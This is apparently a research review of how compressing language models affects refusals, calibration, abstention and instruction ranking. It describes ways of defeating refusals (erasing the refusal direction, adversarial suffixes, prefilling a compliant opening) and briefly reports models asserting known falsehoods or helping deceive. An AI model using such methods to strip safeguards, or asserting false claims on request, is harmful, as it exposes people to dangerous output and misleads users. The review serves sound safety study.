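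A compressed model may stop refusing for four main reasons. It may no longer recognise harm. It may recognise harm but no longer act on it. It may ignore the chat-format markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply, and continue the text as a base model would. Or it may write incoherent text that is neither a refusal nor a useful answer. Each explanation predicts different effects besides the lower refusal rate.

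| What has failed | Internal activity on harmful and harmless requests | Replies to harmful requests | Replies to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Hard to tell apart | Refusals no longer depend on harm | Refused about as often as harmful ones |
| Acting on recognition | Still distinct | Fluent compliance | Normal |
| Chat format | May still be distinct | Text that continues the prompt | The same fault |
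| Coherence | May or may not be distinct | Gibberish or repetition | Gibberish or repetition |

*MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantized models, assumes that they fail to recognise harm because rounding blurs the fine distinctions that recognition depends on. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a small model refused to write a phishing message at 16 bits but wrote a fluent one at 4 bits. The fluency rules out incoherence in that case, but the model could have written the message either because it no longer recognised the harm or because it recognised the harm and complied anyway. Telling these apart requires looking inside the model.

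### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that one pattern in these numbers largely controls refusal in many chat models. To find this refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and subtract one average from the other:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

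Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r, the harmful average minus the harmless average, would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

Researchers calculate this difference at every layer and at several token positions, then test each candidate by changing the activations while the model runs. Erasing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Erasing works by

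x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

where x is an activation, r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x is the projection, which is how far x extends along the direction. In the example r̂ is (1, 0), so an activation of (3, 7) has a projection of 3 and becomes (0, 7). Researchers keep the candidate that does best on both tests.

Compression could affect this mechanism in two ways. The direction could turn, which researchers measure by the cosine similarity between the old and new directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles). Or the direction could stay the same while harmful prompts produce smaller projections onto it, weakening the signal to refuse. A cosine similarity near 1 shows that the direction has barely turned, but the projections could still have shrunk.

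### What pruning and quantization did to the direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the refusal direction in compressed copies of Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They quantized the models with AWQ and with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method. They also removed half the weights, using either Wanda or magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. For Wanda they used two calibration sets, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of harmless instructions.

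In every compressed copy, a single direction in the model's activations still controlled refusal. Erasing it made the copy comply with harmful requests and adding it made the copy refuse harmless ones, so the mechanism survived even the removal of half the weights. Quantization barely changed the direction, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. Pruning changed it substantially, and in most pruned copies the most effective direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model.

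Chhabra and Khalili then measured how often the pruned copies failed to refuse, using 100 harmful requests. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. The last column shows the results for requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of characters designed to get round refusals.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Plain requests not refused (%) | With a suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
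| **Llama 2 7B, original** | | 16 | 9 |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 17 | 13 |
| Wanda, calibrated on harmless text | 0.54 | 17 | 24 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | 60 | 35 |
| **Llama 3 8B, original** | | 1 | 1 |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| Wanda, calibrated on harmless text | 0.90 | 4 | 13 |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that models lose safety when the direction changes, and that this explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. Their numbers support this only loosely. Two of the Llama 2 copies have directions about equally far from the original (0.35 and 0.34), yet one refused plain requests as often as the original and the other failed to refuse 60% of them. In Llama 3, the copy whose direction changed least lost the most refusals. They also measured refusals only in copies whose direction had changed, which left out the quantized ones.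 Kadadekar's probes suggest that this omission matters, because the direction hardly changed even in quantized copies that had lost many refusals.

The calibration set seems to have mattered more than the angle. Wanda preserved more refusals under suffix attacks when its calibration set contained refusals, which would make sense if pruning calibrated on ordinary text removes weights used mainly for refusing. The gaps are only slightly larger than the noise expected from 100 prompts.

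Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned copies by changing the weights W of one layer:

W_new = W + α r (rᵀ W)

Here r is the original model's refusal direction and α is a small number, either 0.01 or 0.02. The change multiplies the part of the layer's output that lies along r by 1 + α|r|² and leaves the rest unchanged. If r had length 5 and α were 0.02, that part would grow by half.

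The repair changed accuracy on five ability tests by at most 2 points, but it only partly restored refusals. In the magnitude-pruned Llama 2, the share of plain requests not refused fell from 60% to about 48%, compared with 16% in the original model. The repair worked better on the Llama 2 copy pruned with Wanda using harmless text, where the success rate of suffixes fell from 24% to about 14%, compared with 9% in the original. In the matching Llama 3 copy, the rate fell only from 13% to about 11%, compared with 1% in the original.

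Strengthening the refusal signal brought some refusals back, so a weak signal caused some of the loss. The rest may reflect other damage, or adjusting one layer by a small fixed amount may not have been enough.

### Recognising danger before the reply begins

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tried to measure recognition directly, before the model writes anything. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in its activations affects those of the last layer, averaged over 100 ordinary texts. The resulting matrix converts the layer's activations into a form that the model's output step can read, and the output step then ranks the whole vocabulary. The top-ranked words are those the model could readily use later, though the ranking isn't a prediction of the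 next word.

They applied the lens at the last position of the prompt and counted how many of the top 100 words in each layer belonged to a fixed list of 170 safety words. They did this for 313 dangerous prompts and for 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The score is

SafetyAUC = P(count on a random dangerous prompt > count on a random harmless prompt)

which is 0.5 if the counts don't distinguish the two kinds of prompt and 1 if they always do.

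The protocol covered six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Two were altered versions of Qwen3 4B, one with its refusal direction erased and one with extra safety training. At 8 bits, no model's score changed by more than 0.011. The table compares the results at 16 and 4 bits. A separate grading program judged which replies were harmful.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful replies (%) | Stock refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
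| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 95.8 → 96.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7 → 5.4 | 75.4 → 78.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8 → 4.8 | 70.6 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4 → 18.8 | 38.3 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 34.5 → 32.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3 4B, refusal direction erased | 0.593 → 0.679 | 90.4 → 87.5 | 0 → 0 |

Rounding to 4 bits clearly weakened recognition only in the smallest model. That counts against the assumption in *MOMAT*, at least for models of 4 billion parameters or more. But harmful replies didn't become more common in any model at 4 bits, so there was no loss of refusals to explain. In Qwen3 1.7B, the recognition score fell while refusals rose slightly, which suggests that small changes in the score have little effect on behaviour.

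The word list also mixes words for refusing with words for risk and illegality, so a model that is about to refuse will score well whether or not it represents the danger separately. This makes the low score of the model without a refusal direction hard to interpret. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that the model only weakly distinguishes dangerous from safe requests internally, but it may still recognise danger and have stopped preparing to refuse. They cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and jailbreaks that suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the harm. Separate lists for the two kinds of word would help distinguish these possibilities. Words outside the list and phrases of several words don't count towards the score.

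A second list, of compliance words, gives some support to the idea that models recognise harm without acting on it. In the three ordinary Qwen models at 4 bits, these words shifted towards dangerous prompts by 0.04 to 0.05 on the same scale. Prosvirnin and colleagues consider rising compliance the main weakness of quantized models. However, Gemma also had more compliance words on dangerous prompts than on harmless ones, apparently because polite refusals use many of the same words, and it still refused 96% of the dangerous prompts.

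Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" can undercount refusals. The safety-trained model never used a stock refusal. It replied to dangerous requests by first pointing out that they were illegal and then offering an alternative. A compressed copy that had merely switched to this kind of wording would appear to have lost its refusals in such a search.

### Whether the copy still respects the chat format

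Chat models learn to refuse after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If compression weakened the marker's effect, a compressed copy might treat a harmful request as a document to continue. Park, Kim and Lee argue in *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026) that compression undermines the safety that depends on this chat format. According to Kaya, they started the assistant's turn in GGUF copies with the beginning of a compliant reply and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

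This kind of test can't show on its own that a copy has stopped following the format, because supplying a compliant opening gets past refusals in full-precision models too. Comparing the same copy with and without the markers is more informative. Chhabra and Khalili's results for Llama 2, which they attacked by changing how the program picks each token, allow this comparison. With the markers, the original failed to refuse 0.6% of requests and the magnitude-pruned copy 1%. Without them, the figures were 27% and 50%. The 60% failure rate on plain requests also came from prompts without markers.

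This copy, with half its weights removed, was still strongly influenced by the chat format. At least under this attack, it had lost many of the refusals that the original made outside the format but almost none of those made inside it. This is nearly the opposite of a format failure. The copy could still write refusals, which also rules out general incoherence.

Distillation gives another test of the idea. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students distilled with the chat format were easier to attack than before distillation. Removing the chat markers at test time did not eliminate this difference in any of the three model families or on either safety test, so oversensitivity to the markers is probably not the whole explanation.

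Supplying the opening of a reply can, however, show where in the reply the change occurs. Rounding Llama 3.2 3B to 4 bits lowered its compliance with the jailbreak prompts by 10.3 points, but when Kaya started the replies with "Sure, here is", the drop was only 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Rounding had evidently changed how this model opened its replies more than how it continued them. The model still wrote coherent replies in the assistant's turn, so the change seems to be in the decision to refuse. Rounding increased refusals here, but a loss of refusals could arise at the same point.

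### When the text breaks down

The simplest way to detect incoherence is to count refusals, harmful answers and gibberish separately. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* did this for several methods. AWQ and GPTQ copies of Gemma, unlike the SmoothQuant copy described earlier, gave as many safe replies as the original and almost no invalid ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ lowered safe replies from 83.3% to 80.6%. Unsafe replies rose by 1.5 points and invalid ones by 1.3, so incoherence accounted for nearly half of the loss. The changes in safe and unsafe replies are within the variation between runs, but the rise in invalid ones slightly exceeds it.

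Pruning can produce a more sudden failure. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the same three categories for a model that reads images as well as text. Rounded to 4 bits, the model coherently refused 33.9% of harmful requests and gave incoherent replies to only 1.9%. When it was pruned with Wanda instead, its behaviour changed sharply between 30% and 50% of weights removed. The study also identified 30 components that seemed critical for refusing. At 50% pruning, the coherent refusal rate was almost the same whether these components were disabled (32.5%) or random ones were (32.6%), which suggests that refusal in this model did not depend on a few vulnerable parts.

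Incoherence can also set in partway through a reply. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that some compressed ones appear safer only because they try to comply and break down before delivering anything. When the compression affected the model's working memory, failures in the final answer rose by about 30%, with no similar jump in ordinary chat models.

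Automated judges often misread damaged or oddly formatted text. In one example from von Rad and colleagues, a model refused in a code that replaces letters with symbols, and the classifier marked the refusal as harmful. The classifier also marked harmful answers as safe when they lacked punctuation. If a compressed model writes strangely, its measured refusal rate can therefore be too low or too high.

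### What truthfulness, refusal and confidence rest on

If a compressed copy can lose refusals but keep its other abilities, one reason might be that refusal depends on structures the model acquired late in training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The same subtraction, applied to true and false statements about simple facts such as which country a city is in, gives a truthfulness direction. This direction was nearly the same before and after later training. Inside the chat version of Llama, a classifier built from the base model's direction sorted statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for one built from the chat model's own direction. The base model's direction was also about as effective as the chat model's own at switching the chat model's verdict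 between true and false.

The refusal direction, by contrast, changed a lot. The table shows how often the chat version of Llama refused after Du and colleagues erased or added directions from different stages of training.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after erasing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |
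| Model trained only on example replies | 36 | 98 |
| The chat model itself | 1 | 100 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model. But some refusal is already present after pretraining. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and adding its direction to the model trained only on example replies made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which make a model's probabilities flatter or sharper without changing their ranking. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they can't explain why chat models differ in confidence from base models, and the cause is still unknown.

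The elasticity argument implies that structures formed in later training are more fragile. If so, compression should damage refusal before it damages the model's internal distinction between true and false. The findings aren't enough to predict what would happen to confidence. Du and colleagues didn't compress any models, so this is all inference.

In the closest available comparison, however, the Llama copy that von Rad and colleagues pruned in the 2:4 pattern lost more of its truthfulness score than of its refusals of misuse. But their truthfulness tests depend on recalling facts, so a model could score worse because it had lost those facts, even if its truthfulness direction were intact. A fair test would compress one model in steps and track its refusal and truthfulness directions, along with how often it refuses and how well it sorts true statements from false.

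### Mild and severe compression

The best explanation for refusals lost after mild compression is that the model still recognises harm but acts on it less reliably. At 8 bits, and mostly at 4, the text stays fluent, the refusal direction stays in place, and models of 4 billion parameters or more still separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Light pruning may work the same way. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* reports that Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal erosion rate of 9% after losing a tenth of its weights and 14% after losing a fifth, while Gemma 2 2B lost few refusals. The evidence is indirect, because *Silent Alarm* measured recognition in copies that hadn't lost refusals, and the studies of copies that had lost them didn't measure recognition separately. The refusal signal alone can't explain the losses either, since Kaya found that it shifted in copies whose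 behaviour stayed the same.

After severe compression, incoherence explains more of the lost refusals, and models can also fail to recognise harmful requests, as Yi 1.5 9B seems to have done with a 2-bit working memory. Failures of the chat format seem most likely in the smallest models at 2 bits, but the evidence for them is the weakest.

Whether compression does mild or severe damage depends on the copy as well as on the number of bits. Agnihotri and colleagues' 4-bit Qwen3 1.7B was largely incoherent, while the 4-bit copy of the same model in *Silent Alarm* refused slightly more often than the original. A developer who wants to repair a copy therefore has to find out whether it still recognises harm. If it does, strengthening the refusal signal may help, but otherwise that would mostly add refusals of harmless requests.

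## Whether honesty and calibration depend on capacity

When a compressed copy of a model makes more false statements than the original, it may have become less willing to admit what it doesn't know, or it may be just as willing but know less. A single "honesty" score doesn't show which has happened, because it combines whether the model knows the truth, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it admits ignorance.

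Capacity limits knowledge, as Jin and colleagues showed by testing factual recall in pruned models. Researchers disagree about whether it also affects models' confidence and their admission of ignorance. Several compression studies conclude that models remain confident in answers they have begun to get wrong. Researchers at OpenAI argue that a model needs less computation to recognise the limits of its knowledge than to answer correctly. If so, a small model could be as honest as a large one.

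### How accuracy, calibration and abstention come apart

A model can lose accuracy without its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rising, if its confidence falls too. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and its accuracy matches its confidence in each half, so it gets 70 right. Two compressed copies each get only 55 right. Copy A keeps the original's confidence and is now overconfident, while copy B gives every answer 55% confidence and has no calibration error.

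| | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 90% confidence | 45 of 50 | 36 of 50 | – |
| Right at 50% confidence | 25 of 50 | 19 of 50 | – |
| Right at 55% confidence | – | – | 55 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 15 points | 0 |
| Wrong answers if the model abstains below 60% confidence | 5 | 14 | 0 |

Copy A's accuracy is 72% at 90% confidence and 38% at 50% confidence, so its calibration error is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 12 = 15 points. This equals its drop in accuracy because its confidence did not change. In the last row, the model must abstain, or say "I don't know", when its confidence is below 60%. Copy A abstains as often as the original but makes almost three times as many false statements. Copy B is perfectly calibrated but abstains on every question, so it makes no false statements.

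### Confidence before and after 4-bit rounding

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) found a pattern like copy A's in an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* They used GPTQ to round 13 models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters to 4 bits. In one of their tests, HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short text. After rounding, four models of about 7 billion parameters were slightly worse at finding the right ending but no less confident in their wrong choices. Their average confidence in wrong choices was 95.0% to 95.6% before rounding and 95.1% to 95.6% after it. The probability they gave to the right ending fell in all four, by 0.6 points in OPT and by 3.1 in LLaMA.

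Their figures for the uncompressed models suggest that the same thing happens in models that were small from the start. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average confidence.

| Uncompressed model, HellaSwag | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Implied confidence (%) |
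|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 29.2 | 62.8 | 92 |
| OPT 1.3B | 41.6 | 52.7 | 94 |
| OPT 13B | 52.4 | 43.0 | 95 |
| BLOOM 560M | 31.6 | 64.8 | 96 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 37.5 | 55.7 | 93 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46.5 | 48.5 | 95 |

The smallest OPT model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, yet it was almost as confident as one with a hundred times as many parameters. Nearly all the difference in calibration between the sizes comes from accuracy.

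Part of this extreme confidence comes from the way Proskurina and colleagues measured it. They multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an ending, so a slight preference at each token becomes a large one overall. If one ending is 1.2 times as probable as another at each of 20 tokens, it is 38 times as probable overall, or about 97% confidence. A measure this close to its maximum could miss a moderate fall in confidence.

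Proskurina and colleagues also found that rounding shifted confidence most on questions where the original model had been unsure. This fits the argument from margins, but the same pattern would appear if rounding shifted every answer by the same amount on the log-odds scale. A shift of 0.2 on that scale moves a 50% answer by 5 percentage points and a 95% answer by 1.

### Confidence in answers the original got right

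The broadest recent evidence comes from Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with 11 methods at various strengths, making 35 copies of each model. They then asked factual questions, about 14,000 of them from the PopQA test, and identified the lost answers, which the original model got right and the copy got wrong. The table shows their results for Llama. The confidence column covers questions about obscure subjects.

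| Compression | Share of right answers lost (%) | Median confidence in the new wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 22.3 | 0.50 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 22.6 | 0.51 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0 | 0.46 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 53.0 | 0.38 |
| GPTQ, 2 bits | 97.3 | 0.03 |

Even after mild compression, which barely changed the usual quality measures, Llama got more than a fifth of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Its median confidence in these new wrong answers was even higher for popular subjects, at 0.60 with 4-bit GPTQ.

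Confidence didn't fall steadily as compression increased. It was higher when Wanda and SparseGPT removed weights in the 2:4 pattern than in the looser 4:8 pattern, although Wanda's 2:4 copy of Llama lost more answers (71.5% against 64.7%). Removing 15% of Qwen's layers instead of 10% raised the share of lost answers from 58.3% to 61.2%, and median confidence in them from 0.62 to 0.72. The amount of loss also depended on the model. When Wu and colleagues used another method to remove up to a fifth of the layers, Qwen lost 21% to 24% of its correct answers and Llama lost 43% to 79%.

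Wu and colleagues conclude that compressed models often remain confident in their new mistakes. How strongly this indicates overconfidence depends on how confidence was measured. The raw score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, which mixes certainty about the fact with certainty about the wording. If a six-token answer has five predictable tokens at 99% and a name at 30%, the score is 81%. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues recalibrated each copy's scores. They used a fifth of the questions to measure how often answers with a given raw score were right, then used that frequency as the confidence for the remaining questions. A confidence of 0.5 therefore means that answers with similar raw scores were right about half the time.

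Even on a recalibrated scale, some wrong answers must have high confidence. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, 40 of them are wrong. So a median of 0.5 on lost answers isn't in itself a sign of overconfidence. Recalibration also explains the fall to 0.03 at 2 bits. That copy got only 1% of the questions right, so recalibration had to push almost every confidence towards zero, however high it had been. Another 2-bit copy, made with a method called OmniQuant, kept a median of about 0.4 with an accuracy below 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the recalibration. Llama had originally answered 26% of the questions correctly, so the lost answers were about a quarter of the test. If half of them had a confidence of at least 0.4, those answers alone would bring average confidence across the test to nearly 5%, more than twice the accuracy.

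Calibration error on PopQA fell in 100 of the 105 copies. Wu and colleagues warn that the largest improvements came where accuracy and confidence had both collapsed, as in copy B, so the drop may not mean that compression improves calibration. They had also recalibrated every copy, so the errors were measured on the adjusted scores and not on the confidence a user would see.

The study still supports the narrower claim that a copy's confidence doesn't identify which answers it has lost. After recalibration, Llama's average confidence should have been close to its accuracy of roughly a quarter, but under mild compression its median confidence in lost answers was about twice that. A user who trusted only the copy's more confident answers would have trusted many of the lost ones.

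On PopQA, 93 of the 105 copies lost a larger share of their right answers about popular subjects than about obscure ones. On a second test, Head-to-Tail, only 48 of the 105 did. A subject's popularity is therefore a poor guide to whether compression has damaged a model's answers about it.

### What happens when attention layers are removed

Compression can change a model's confidence before it changes any answers. An error of 0.8 in log-odds turns 90% confidence into 95% or 80%, depending on its direction, without changing the answer. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss this. Calibration is therefore a strong candidate for what is lost first, if "first" means at the mildest compression.

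Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, found some evidence that shrinking a model can harm its calibration. They tested five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, removing up to 16 of the attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones. They started with the layers that changed their input least. Accuracy often held up. Mistral 7B, for example, dropped only about a point on grade-school science questions when they removed eight of its 32 attention layers. But calibration worsened in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test for Mistral and two Llama models.

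Calibration worsened in only 9 of 16 combinations for the two Qwen3 models, and their calibration error fell on sentiment tests. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning lowered both Qwen's confidence and its accuracy, which narrowed the gap between them. If Qwen was overconfident to begin with, its confidence must have fallen by more than its accuracy. Although calibration improved on sentiment tests, the larger Qwen model's accuracy on one of them dropped from 91.9% to 84.3% when it lost 16 layers. Qwen also shows that a model's confidence can fall as it loses ability.

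Some of the changes in calibration may be noise. On the sentiment and textual inference tests, calibration error rose and fell independently of accuracy in all 25 combinations, compared with 5 of 15 on the multiple-choice science tests. Tropeano and colleagues think this is because the sentiment and inference answers are only a word or two long, so an error in a single token can change the measured confidence a lot, whereas such errors partly cancel over a longer answer. The original Llama 2 also scored 49% on a sentiment test with two options, so it was already guessing, and a rise in calibration error there can't come from lost knowledge.

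### The case that a small model can know its limits

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains false answers mainly by how developers train and grade models. It starts with the base model, which learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only by having seen them. The paper proves that, for a calibrated base model of any size, the share of such facts it gets wrong will be at least about the share that appears exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

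Limited capacity adds further errors. For a test with C options and no way to abstain, the theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 (1 − 1/C) × m

where m is the lowest rate at which any model of that kind misjudges whether an answer is valid. Their example is an old type of model that sees only the previous two words. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences look the same to it, so m is 1/2, C is 2, and the model must be wrong at least half the time. With an option to say "I don't know", it could avoid the error without any more capacity.

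Models rarely take that option, according to Kalai and colleagues, because the usual grading gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score than silence. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

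p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering when 95% sure gains 0.5 points on average, and answering when 80% sure loses 1. A model trained on such scores would have a reason to abstain whenever its confidence was below the threshold.

Calibration does not require a model to know much, since even a model that only guesses can be perfectly calibrated. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), argues that a small model can find it easier to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, but one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

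Evidence from GPT-4 also suggests that training affects calibration. On multiple-choice questions where the model only had to pick a letter, the base version was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. The network's size presumably didn't change, so a loss of capacity can't explain the decline.

The argument applies more easily to a model trained small than to a compressed one. Compression removes scattered facts rather than whole subjects, so it leaves a model like the one that knows a little Māori. The original model may also have learned when to abstain through rewards that reflected what it knew before compression. If it learned to abstain when it is uncertain about a particular question, the compressed copy may start to abstain on the facts it has lost. If it learned a list of topics to be careful about, the copy will keep answering the same questions as before.

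### Abstention in recent small and large models

OpenAI's announcement reports how two small models from successive generations did on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%.

Unless the newer model knew far more than o4-mini, it must have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Its share of right answers was only 2 points lower than o4-mini's, whereas o4-mini's share would have halved to about 12% if it had withheld 52% of its answers at random. More than half of the answers the newer model did give were still wrong.

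The table lists these models alongside two large ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on an internal test of hard factual questions. The newsletter karozieminski reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, another knowledge test. The last column shows how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on the questions it didn't get right.

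| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong, as a share of those not right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (small) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (small) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 33 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (large) | 60 | 27 | 13 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5 (large) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |

The large models knew far more of the answers but admitted ignorance less often than gpt-5-thinking-mini when they didn't know. The tests differ in difficulty, which affects how easily a model can tell that it doesn't know, so small differences in the last column would mean little. But the gap between the two small models, measured on the same test, is larger than any gap between a small model and a large one in the table. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that training has a strong effect on abstention. It doesn't show that size has no effect. Testing that would require a small and a large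 model of the same generation, trained the same way and given the same questions.

Anthropic's reports on its newer models also show abstention changing without a cut in capacity. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is slightly lower. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, although it is less aligned overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models.

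### Lost knowledge or lost honesty

Loss of knowledge explains the compression results better than loss of honesty. Compressed models give wrong answers to questions the original model got right, and their confidence often doesn't drop enough to warn the user. The evidence that confidence stays nearly constant is weaker, because the measure behind it was close to its maximum in the 2024 study, and Qwen's confidence seems to have fallen after pruning.

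None of these compression studies tested whether a compressed model still admits when it doesn't know something. Proskurina et al. and Tropeano et al. made the models choose from given options. Wu et al. let them write their own replies, but counted a reply as right only if it contained the correct answer. A compressed model that replaced a right answer with "I don't know" would have been scored as losing knowledge. Because the rest of that phrase is predictable once it begins, the reply could even have been scored as confidently wrong. Some of the errors in Wu et al.'s results could therefore be honest abstentions.

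To show that a model has become less honest, a test would have to find it giving a false answer to a question that it answers correctly when asked neutrally. Anthropic found this behaviour in Mythos 5.1, a large model that had not lost knowledge. When it judges the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. The closest result for compressed models comes from Agnihotri and colleagues, who found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 4B complied with deceptive requests more often than the original. Their test measures whether a model will help a user deceive someone, which can change even if the model remains truthful about what it knows.

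## Whether smaller models lose the ranking of instructions

A developer who builds a product on a small model needs it to follow the developer's instructions even when a user or a web page contradicts them. Small models often fail at this, but many large ones do too, so it is unclear how much the skill depends on capacity.

### What ranking instructions requires

Suppose a user asks for an English summary of a product review, and the review contains the sentence "Reply only in French". The model receives the request and the review as one sequence of tokens, with short markers showing where each party's text begins. It has to identify who wrote what, detect the conflict, and ignore the lower-ranked instruction, even though it was trained to follow instructions. Compression could impair any of these steps.

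Some evidence suggests that models have trouble telling apart the sources of their instructions. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting instructions in six languages. Twelve of the models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two were in different languages, and the average gain was 3 points. Moon and colleagues hypothesise that the change of language may help a model tell the instructions apart.

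A model can point out that two instructions conflict and still not follow the higher-ranked one. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words". The system message gave one rule and the user's message gave the other. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model pointed out the conflict in 20.3% of its replies. In those replies, it obeyed the system's rule 31% of the time and the user's 38% of the time.

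Models are worst at ignoring a lower-ranked instruction when it is also the most recent. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models formatting rules in a system message, followed by a two-turn conversation. The models' average score for following the rules was 59.5% when only the first turn contradicted them, and 17.7% when the latest user message did too.

### The conflict ratio

As noted earlier, a low score under conflict may only mean that the model can't follow the higher-ranked instruction at all. Moon and colleagues therefore use the ratio

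conflict ratio = score with a conflicting lower-ranked instruction / score without one

A hypothetical pair of models shows why this matters.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the system instruction, no conflict | 60% | 90% |
| Follows the system instruction, user contradicts it | 30% | 45% |
| Points lost to the conflict | 30 | 45 |
| Conflict ratio | 50% | 50% |

A conflict between instructions halves both models' scores, so the larger model is better at following instructions but no better at ranking them. Comparing only the scores under conflict makes the larger model seem better at ranking, while comparing the points lost makes it seem worse.

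*IHEval* found that larger models generally scored higher under conflict, but that in most families the gap between scores with and without a conflict widened with size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models' ability to resolve conflicts improves more slowly with size than their ability to follow instructions. This is true in points, but the ratio between the two scores can stay the same while the gap widens, as it does in the table.

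### Two tests that disagree about the same pair

*IHEval* has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, covering formatting rules, password protection, tool use, and language tasks such as translation. Zhang and colleagues ran each task with all instructions merged into one message, with instructions split between sources that agree, and with the sources in conflict. GPT-4o scored 91.9% on the merged version and 70.0% under conflict, which is 76% of its merged score. The smaller GPT-4o mini did almost as well on the merged version, at 89.6%, but scored only 44.3% under conflict, which is 49% of its merged score.

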